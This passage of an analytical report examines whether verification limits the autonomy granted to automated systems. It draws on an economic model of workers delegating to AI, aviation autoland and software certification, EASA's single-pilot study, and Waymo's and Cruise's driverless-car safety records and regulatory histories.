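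Han's prediction also depends on someone enforcing the ceiling. Banks in the United States follow official guidance on managing model risk, but Han notes that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI. Lenders still have to explain why they refuse a loan, but for other uses of agents, banks may face less pressure to keep evidence than Han assumes.

### When a worker skips the check

In practice an employee often decides whether to check, though both theories treat the institution as a single decision-maker. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker's stake, meaning the reward for success plus the penalty for failure, is 14 units,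 and the institution's is 26.

Suppose doing a task by hand takes a worker 3 units of effort. Passing it to the AI saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss the worker values at 1.4 units, so the worker is 1.6 units better off. The institution loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and values the saved effort at only 0.9, so it is 1.7 units worse off.

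Checking could make up for this, but only if the worker is good at it. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and redoing a failed task is worth 7.5 units to this worker after subtracting the effort, so catching every error would be worth about 2.6 units per task. A thorough check takes 1 unit of effort. A worker who would catch 23% of the errors would gain only 0.6 units, less than the effort of checking, and a lighter check would not be worthwhile either. A worker who would catch two-thirds of them would gain 1.75 units and so has good reason to check. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in ability can change a worker's choice, so supervision may collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually.

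A better AI system can make the institution worse off. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand but is poor at spotting errors. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker would lose 1.4 units by delegating and save only 1, so they do the task themselves. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker would lose only 0.7 units by delegating, so they hand over the task and don't check the result. The institution loses 1 unit overall. Here greater capability increases delegation without any increase in checking, which we would not expect if verification set a ceiling on delegation.

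This result arises even though the worker in the basic model knows exactly how reliable the AI is, because the worker has to do the checking while the institution gets most of the benefit. Paying workers for checks that a manager can observe therefore helps, and in the paper's example it leads a wider range of workers to check.

The only data in the paper come from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, and took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 14 cases. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model. The mechanism behind the model has somewhat more support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on studies in which people engaged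 more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. But nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that can work on long tasks.

If employees behave this way, Han's prediction and that of Catalini, Hui and Wu could both come true in the same bank. Its written policy might always require a person to approve what agents do, while the people giving approval stop reading what they approve. Someone who measured autonomy from the policy would then find a limit that the staff do not apply in practice. Catalini, Hui and Wu also cite accounts of employees who secretly use AI to produce more, in which case the institution has not granted the machine any authority.

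### What decides between the predictions

Verification is most likely to limit delegation where the institution that deploys the machine pays for its failures. In the example, a company that pays the full $100,000 for each failure has the same reason as everyone else to insist on 6,000 trials. The company wants less evidence as its share falls, and if it paid less than $50 per failure, it would profit even from a machine that failed every time.

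Liability has little effect unless somebody notices the failure and can trace it to the machine. An applicant knows that a bank has refused a loan and can demand a reason. A security flaw in AI-written software may stay hidden for years, and by then several companies may have changed the code. The firm that deployed the agent may therefore never pay, even if it is legally liable. The records that Han wants banks to keep for auditors would also make such failures easier to trace, which could give firms a stronger incentive to check their machines' decisions.

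It also matters whether the institution can undo a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists reversibility, along with verifiability, among the features of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it. If the company in the example could detect every failure within a day and repair it for $200, then 12 clean trials, costing $240, would be enough. It can therefore be sensible to deploy a machine on little evidence. Such a deployment supports the theory of Catalini, Hui and Wu only if the failures do serious harm and other people bear that harm.

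The early market for AI products fits both predictions. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out that the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Han's theory also suggests that delegation would begin with such tasks. But early models were also comparatively good at these tasks, so we cannot use this pattern to separate the effect of verification from that of capability.

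Han proposes a more direct test: examining the approvals that banks' model-risk committees give to AI systems. If the ability to verify sets the ceiling, a more capable system should receive no more authority than a weaker one when the bank can verify both equally well. Researchers would also need to look at firms that face little liability to distinguish Han's theory from that of Catalini, Hui and Wu. Han's ceiling should still hold at those firms, whereas Catalini, Hui and Wu would expect them to keep giving agents more authority.

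## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

On a long airline flight the autopilot does most of the flying, and many airliners can land themselves. European rules still require two pilots on every commercial jet flight and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aviation is a good test of whether verification limits autonomy, because regulators have let machines take over flying tasks one at a time and have usually asked for evidence first.

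### How autopilots gained authority

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser in Paris in 1914 by flying with his hands off the controls. By the 1930s autopilots could hold a heading and an altitude, and later ones could follow radio beams and programmed routes. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic, including take-off and landing, without anyone touching the flight controls. But no airliner carrying passengers made an automatic touchdown until a British Trident did in 1965, and airlines could not rely on automatic landing in thick fog until the early 1970s.

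Proving that automatic landing was safe took up part of that time. British regulators based their target on human pilots, who then had a fatal accident in roughly one landing in a million, and asked for automatic landing to be ten times safer. By the rule of three, showing this by counting accidents would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident.

Engineers avoided the count by measuring where the aircraft touched down, which gives useful information even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose touchdowns follow a normal distribution around the runway's centreline, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The aircraft will then land more than 15 metres off the centreline about once in 1.7 million landings. A hundred landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 7%. But extreme landings may not follow the same curve as ordinary ones, so engineers also simulate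 many thousands of landings with different winds, weights and beam errors, and compare the simulator with real flights. European rules now allow the outer wheels to land more than 21 metres from the centreline at most once in a million landings.

Equipment can also fail during the landing, so designers add redundancy. A *fail-passive* system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft in steady flight. The pilot must then take over, and so has to see the runway before descending below a set height, usually 50 feet. A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing after a fault, so it can be used even when the pilot can't see the runway before touchdown. The Trident did this with three parallel channels, two of which could outvote a faulty third.

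The last 30 seconds of a landing matter most, and a failure is unlikely in so short a time. If one channel fails on average once in 1,000 hours, it has a 1 in 120,000 chance of failing in those 30 seconds. If the three channels fail independently, at least two will fail during that time in about one landing in 5 billion. The assumption of independence is easier to justify for worn components than for software, because separate software teams tend to make the same mistakes.

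Airlines may use automatic landing in fog only with trained crews and on runways with suitable lights and a protected radio beam. Air traffic controllers leave larger gaps between arrivals, because another aircraft can disturb the beam. Manufacturers set wind limits for automatic landing, such as a 20-knot crosswind for the Airbus A320, so pilots have to land by hand in some of the most difficult weather. Pilots also supervise every automatic landing and can abandon it.

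Regulators approved the Trident in stages to land in lower visibility, as the thesis predicts. But the 1947 flight is weaker support than it seems, because engineers still had to develop the redundant channels that made automatic landing safe. Lack of proof was therefore only part of the reason for the delay.

### How certification gets round the limits of testing

A new airliner enters service after a few thousand hours of test flights, far too few to demonstrate the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Engineers therefore work out what each possible failure would do to the aircraft. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more rigorously developers must build and check any software involved.

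| Worst effect of a failure | Most frequent acceptable rate, per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
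| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The rates apply to equipment such as sensors and pumps, whose failures engineers can count and combine. Nobody calculates a failure rate for the software. Instead, developers must meet a list of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and at higher levels someone independent must check more of the work. Tests must run every statement in the program at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

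The standard also relies on traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Suppose a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the lines that check the height and the wheels, and a tester can try 499 and 501 feet. If some code matches no requirement, the developers have to justify or remove it, because it might do something nobody intended.

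Regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for an airliner's equipment, but nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives gives its software a failure rate of one in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates the case for software when it cites aviation as proof that regulators can set such thresholds for highly complex systems. Regulators accept the software process because it is thorough and because airliners built this way have a very good record. The process also depends on rating the severity of a failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do for a flight-control function of the 737 MAX.

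### Why a trained neural network does not fit

A neural network that finds runways in camera images may contain millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network's answers match a set of labelled pictures. A reviewer cannot trace the requirement to find the runway to a particular weight, because no particular weight implements it. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, made the same point in a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*. They said that engineers design ordinary software for other people to read, but cannot directly trace the low-level design a machine produces to the system's purpose.

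Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture can exercise practically every line of its code. A developer could report complete statement coverage after one test. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) compared a sign-reading network with DO-178C objective by objective, but left out structural coverage because it would not be representative.

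*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the mismatch to networks being non-deterministic, so that testers cannot rely on a repeated test giving the same result. But a network whose weights are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same picture. The harder problem is that a correct answer to one picture guarantees nothing about a slightly different one. The paper also quotes a better description from earlier work done for Europe's aviation regulator, in which the link between requirements and implementation is called "statistical rather than deterministic".

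Engineers can get around this when they already know the right answer for every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The full table of correct advice for the newest such system takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. For two simplified versions of the table, Christensen and colleagues checked the network against every entry and stored the correct answer wherever it was wrong. Their best networks got at least 97% of entries right, so the table of corrections was small.

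The combined system is exactly right at every point in the table, but this alone does not guarantee that it is right between those points. The method also needs a complete table to start from, and nobody can write one for every picture a camera might take of a runway or every way a tired pilot might behave.

### The rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules that fill part of this gap. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

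EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, setting out general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. This proposal, which is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, had not appeared by September either. In June EASA released draft guidance on Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent, but the guidance is exploratory and does not permit anything.

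Industry has been writing a companion standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In the autumn, EUROCAE's working group page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers also can't use it for anything above level C. A network that warns of a runway overrun might qualify. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names such alerts as a likely first application, followed by detecting other traffic. A network that landed the aircraft in place of the crew would normally need level A.

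This limit is the clearest evidence in aviation for the thesis. The committee explains it as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Even a network that never made a mistake would be limited to level C under this standard until someone found an accepted way to demonstrate its reliability. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, similarly concludes that safety-critical uses require significant advances in assurance and certification.

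### The European study of flying with one pilot

Airliners carried radio operators, navigators and flight engineers until equipment took over their tasks. Removing one of the two remaining pilots is different because part of each pilot's job is to catch the other's mistakes and to take over if the other collapses.

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. Under *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a study of whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

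Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) compares a lone pilot with a normal crew in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and one experiment each in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the concept tested, the resting pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes. In its summary, EASA says that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and lists five main problems.

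Airliners still carry two pilots partly because one can notice when the other becomes incapacitated. In an old simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that does as well. Another reason is fatigue. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

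Waking the other pilot may not help immediately, because people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect known as sleep inertia. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would have to wake up first.

The study also found no substitute for cross-checking. In a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The fifth problem is that the lone pilot must stay strapped in for the whole period, while healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average.

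Few pilots took part in the simulator experiments, so the results are only suggestive. In one favourable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well after a solo period that had been cut short, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

### Is evidence missing, or capability?

Some of the doubts Rutten and colleagues raise come from missing evidence. Manufacturers told them that the aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and help the returning pilot catch up, but gave no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work. The systems may already be good enough, in which case publishing test results could change the study's conclusion.

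Other doubts are about capability. The detectors the researchers could examine are slower and less accurate than a second pilot, and current technology cannot cross-check every decision. EASA took the current cockpit as its reference and says new cockpit technology must come before it explores these operations further. More testing of current cockpits would mostly confirm their shortcomings. Capability is therefore the first constraint on approval, and evidence would become the main one once manufacturers had built the new equipment.

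EASA wants that evidence to come from flights with two pilots. This is sensible because the second pilot still protects the passengers while the system is being tested. But evidence about the rarest events will accumulate slowly. Complete medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours, so ordinary flights will provide few real cases for testing a detector, and engineers will have to rely on simulations and volunteers.

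Flying the whole way with one pilot would require much more automation. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, point out that a pilot may collapse during take-off, when even a short delay can be fatal. The aircraft would then have to either stop by itself or take off, choose an airport and land by itself. They conclude that, in practice, an aircraft must be capable of almost fully autonomous flight before the second pilot can be removed.

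They also cite US accident data from the 1980s. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and in all of them the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and similar flights recorded 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Regulators still allow one pilot in many small aircraft, including some jets on private flights, partly because an accident would kill fewer people.

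Manufacturers argue that today's automation, combined with new systems, procedures and training, can support a lone pilot during cruise. Airbus has listed what such an aircraft should do, including managing incapacitation, reducing workload, recovering from abnormal events and allowing safe toilet breaks. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Airbus has also worked with Cathay Pacific on a version for the A350. Pilots' unions reject the idea as driven by profit and want at least two pilots at the controls. Their joint paper on AI, described by de Vos (2026) in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, is similarly firm about human authority. The unions' demand does not depend on test results, so better verification alone would probably not satisfy them.

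Both sides have money at stake, though perhaps less than one would expect. Rutten and colleagues foresaw costs for equipment, procedures and training. They thought savings were unlikely unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they did not expect regulators to do so. An institution has little reason to pay for a long verification programme if the machine would not save it much money.

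### What happens without the machine

Garmin's emergency Autoland can land an aircraft when nobody aboard is able to fly it, which EASA will not yet rely on an airliner to do. The main difference is what would happen without the system. If the only pilot has collapsed and no passenger can fly, nearly everyone aboard would die without an automatic landing, so a system that failed in one landing out of 100 would still save about 99 flights out of 100. Showing that a system fails no more often than that takes about 300 landings without a failure.

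In everyday use, the alternative to the system is a healthy pilot. Even if healthy pilots crashed once in 100,000 landings, the same system would be 1,000 times as dangerous. Showing that a better system was no worse than the pilots would take about 300,000 landings without a crash. A regulator can apply the same principle in both cases, that the machine should leave people safer than they would otherwise be, and still require 1,000 times as many landings for everyday use.

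The lower requirement covers the landing, but not everything the system might do. The system is also aboard every ordinary flight, where taking over from a healthy pilot could cause an accident, so engineers have to show that such a takeover almost never happens or that the pilot can easily cancel it.

The system's one known emergency use, over Colorado in December 2025, does little to show that it is reliable. At 95% confidence, a single success is compatible with a system that fails 19 times out of 20, so nearly all the evidence still comes from tests.

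Similar reasoning might help the case for an airliner with one pilot. Suppose the pilot collapses once in a million flight hours, and regulators accept one resulting catastrophe per billion hours. The backup system could then fail in one of every 1,000 emergencies, and demonstrating that it meets this limit would take about 3,000 trials. But pilots who answered the EASA survey had noticed subtle incapacitation, including severe fatigue, in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. If the system had to step in for only one in 100 of these cases, it would be needed 20 times in a million hours and could fail only once in every 20,000 times it was needed. It would also have to recognise each case correctly.

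### A permission withdrawn after forty years

Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 28 September 2026 the FAA published a notice ending the exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. The jets are certified for two pilots, but the FAA had allowed single-pilot flights under certain conditions since 1984. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of aircraft affected at roughly 1,250.

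The original decision rested on very little proof. Other versions of the same jet, certified under the rules for small aircraft, could already fly with one pilot if they carried extra equipment. In 1984, the FAA reasoned that no data specifically showed these flights were less safe than two-pilot flights in the larger versions. It also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide whether to change the general rule. EASA now asks for evidence of equal safety instead of accepting a lack of evidence of harm, as the FAA did.

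In its notice ending the exemptions, the FAA cited safety concerns and a review that found widespread non-compliance with the conditions for flying with one pilot. It did not attribute the decision to a change in the aircraft. The case fits the claim that permission follows evidence, but only loosely, because the permission lasted for more than forty years.

The strength of the evidence is also unclear. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, conceded that the decision looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data. Two groups representing operators and pilots asked the FAA to release the data and later requested a 90-day pause (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). Without the data, outsiders cannot tell whether single-pilot flights had more accidents or whether the main problem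 was missing training. In October, Bedford said that extra training and aircraft modifications could justify considering a new permission (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026).

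## What had to be shown before cars could run without a driver?

Cars are already allowed to carry passengers with nobody at the controls, which regulators still do not allow airliners to do. Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It opened this service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, years before its cars could have driven the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock had calculated would be needed. No US regulator had asked for those miles. Waymo itself decided that the cars were ready, relying on several weaker kinds of evidence and on limiting the service to an area small enough for that evidence to cover.

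### From safety drivers to empty seats

Waymo first tested its cars with trained employees at the wheel, who took over when something looked dangerous. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this driving. Engineers simulated what the car would have done without each takeover and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 12 reported crashes, 5 reported injuries and 0.07 deaths over the same distance. Waymo therefore had enough miles to detect a moderate or large difference in minor collisions, but too few to learn anything about deaths.

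The first driverless stage covered about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 6.1 million supervised miles. Littlewood and Strigini's formula estimates the chance of avoiding future failures from the past record alone. If the supervised miles had included no life-threatening crash, real or simulated, the formula would give a 99% chance of driving the next 74,000 miles without one. Researchers call expansion in such stages confidence bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument that developers cannot avoid bootstrapping, because any claim of safety made before deployment may be wrong.

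Later stages were much larger. Waymo reported about a million driverless miles in San Francisco under its pilot permit before California let it charge for driverless rides across the city in August 2023. By the end of 2024 its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million a year later. If a kind of failure did not appear in the first 50 million miles, the same formula gives only a 29% chance of avoiding it in the next 120 million. So for the rarest failures, Waymo expanded faster than its driving record alone could justify.

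In California, two agencies must give approval before Waymo can carry passengers in a new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating domain, relying heavily on the company's own certification that it has tested the cars and found them safe. The Public Utilities Commission then approves a plan for protecting passengers. Until November 2025, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles. On 21 November the DMV approved a much larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new type of vehicle. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) followed on 14 August, almost nine months later. The delay may reflect procedure as much as missing evidence.

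### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe enough

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the risk left after all precautions is low enough to accept. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the equipment, such as a sensor that fails. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as turning across a cyclist's path. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranded car that blocks a fire engine.

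Engineers set acceptance criteria for each layer, which are the results a car must achieve before release. The criteria for driving behaviour depend on how severe a collision could be and whether the Waymo car started the conflict or had to respond to someone else. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria for judging whether a system is ready. Much of the evidence before release consists of predictions from simulation and test drives. Waymo later compares these predictions with what happens on the road, which tests its prediction method as well as the car.

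In one simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results suggest that the software can prevent many of the deaths that people cause. They can't show whether it would cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't, because every case began with a human mistake.

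Waymo chooses the criteria, produces most of the evidence and approves the release. It also acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method for building a safety case. The closest thing to one is UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, which US law does not require companies to follow. It lists hazards and common errors in reasoning that a developer has to address, and calls for independent assessment and for indicators that would show when an assumption has failed in service. But it does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test, so two companies could both conform to it with very different levels of risk.

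### Why a small operating domain helped

A million test miles would cover each street in a city with 2,000 miles of streets about 500 times on average, but would miss most of the roughly four million miles of public road in the United States. Waymo started in one sunny suburb, where it could learn the roads in detail and leave out snow and freeways. It then had to argue only that the car could handle the hazards of that place. It could also compare the car with people driving on similar roads, which is fairer than a comparison with a national average.

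Evidence from one domain may not apply to the next. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have been in about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of having no such crashes, so the Atlanta miles prove little about serious crashes without the record from other cities. To use that record, an assessor has to argue that Atlanta is similar enough to those cities.

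### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company counts every relevant crash, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

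| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they raised the human injury rate to allow for this. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

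Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work for a research institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in their independent study, *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read descriptions of hundreds of crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

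In San Francisco, the safety benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or about 1.9 after adding unreported crashes. The same adjustment makes the two sources agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The gap probably remains in San Francisco because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and about 64% below the adjusted figure from Teoh and colleagues.

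Some of the benefit comes from cars driving with nobody inside. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car to be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because crashes that set off an airbag fell just as much as crashes that injured someone, and airbags can deploy in an empty car.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars have reduced some types of crash much more than others. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. Waymo's injury crashes are also less likely to be serious or fatal: fewer than 2% are, compared with about 6% of those expected for human drivers. An assessor who had used the human ratio to estimate Waymo's serious crashes from its minor ones would have predicted about ten instead of three. That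 estimate would have been too high, but nobody could have known in advance that it would err in that direction.

### Can the data say anything about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low to detect a significant difference. A rough calculation suggests that the mileage is getting close to enough. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

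Waymo has had three crashes in the most serious category, which includes any that police reports identify as fatal. If none were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so well. If all three were fatal, the chance would be about 15%, too high to rule out luck. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025. The Waymo was empty and did not cause the crash, but the crash counts regardless of fault. The estimate that human drivers would have had six fatal crashes over the same distance is also uncertain, because Waymo divides its miles between cities differently than they do.

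Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant software updates also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that splitting the record by version would leave too little data in each part. That is a fair point, and more than a third of all its miles come from the first half of 2026. Even so, the record averages many versions, and a dangerous fault in the newest one would barely affect that average at first.

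### The freeway ban

None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in California in November 2025, after years of testing there. In April and May 2026 its cars drove into closed construction areas on freeways at least 13 times, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

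Waymo gradually restored freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and around the same time another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. California's DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other cities too, but kept testing there with specialists at the wheel. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the California ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

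The ban is mainly about capability, since Waymo has to change how the cars behave before it can gather evidence that they are safe. The November incidents caused no collision or injury, so crash statistics would not have revealed the danger. The DMV also limited the ban to freeways and let Waymo's much larger record on ordinary streets stand as evidence of safety there. This fits the idea that a machine should be allowed to operate only where it has been shown to be safe.

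Waymo's cars have had problems on ordinary roads as well. Federal crash investigators are examining a case in which one hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo also recalled nearly all its cars in 2026 after one slowed for a flooded road but did not stop, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

### How Cruise lost its permits

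On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed only the video up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had intended to play the video without explaining it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out what they had missed. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that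 the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and separately admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

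There were real doubts about safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often per mile in San Francisco than the human drivers in its comparison, while Waymo's crashed less often. The Cruise figure covered only about 750,000 miles and included minor crashes. The incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian also exposed a specific fault, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to fix it.

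The DMV left Cruise's permits in place for three weeks after the crash, and withdrew them 11 days after it saw the rest of the video. The video was evidence both of a dangerous fault and of what Cruise had left out, so the timing alone cannot establish which one led the DMV to act. The best explanation is that both did, and that the loss of trust made the penalty broader. A software fault can justify a recall or a limit on where the cars may drive, as it did for Waymo in 2026. But Cruise could not restore trust by improving the car, because a regulator that suspects a company of hiding a serious fact has reason to doubt its other reports too, and in California those reports supply most of the evidence.

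### Tesla's different route

Waymo removed the driver in a small area and then expanded that area, whereas Tesla kept the driver and released its software across North America. Since late 2022, any customer there has been able to buy what Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can steer and brake on most roads, but the person at the wheel must supervise it and remains legally responsible. Tesla therefore did not need a driverless permit, and its customers have driven billions of miles with the system.

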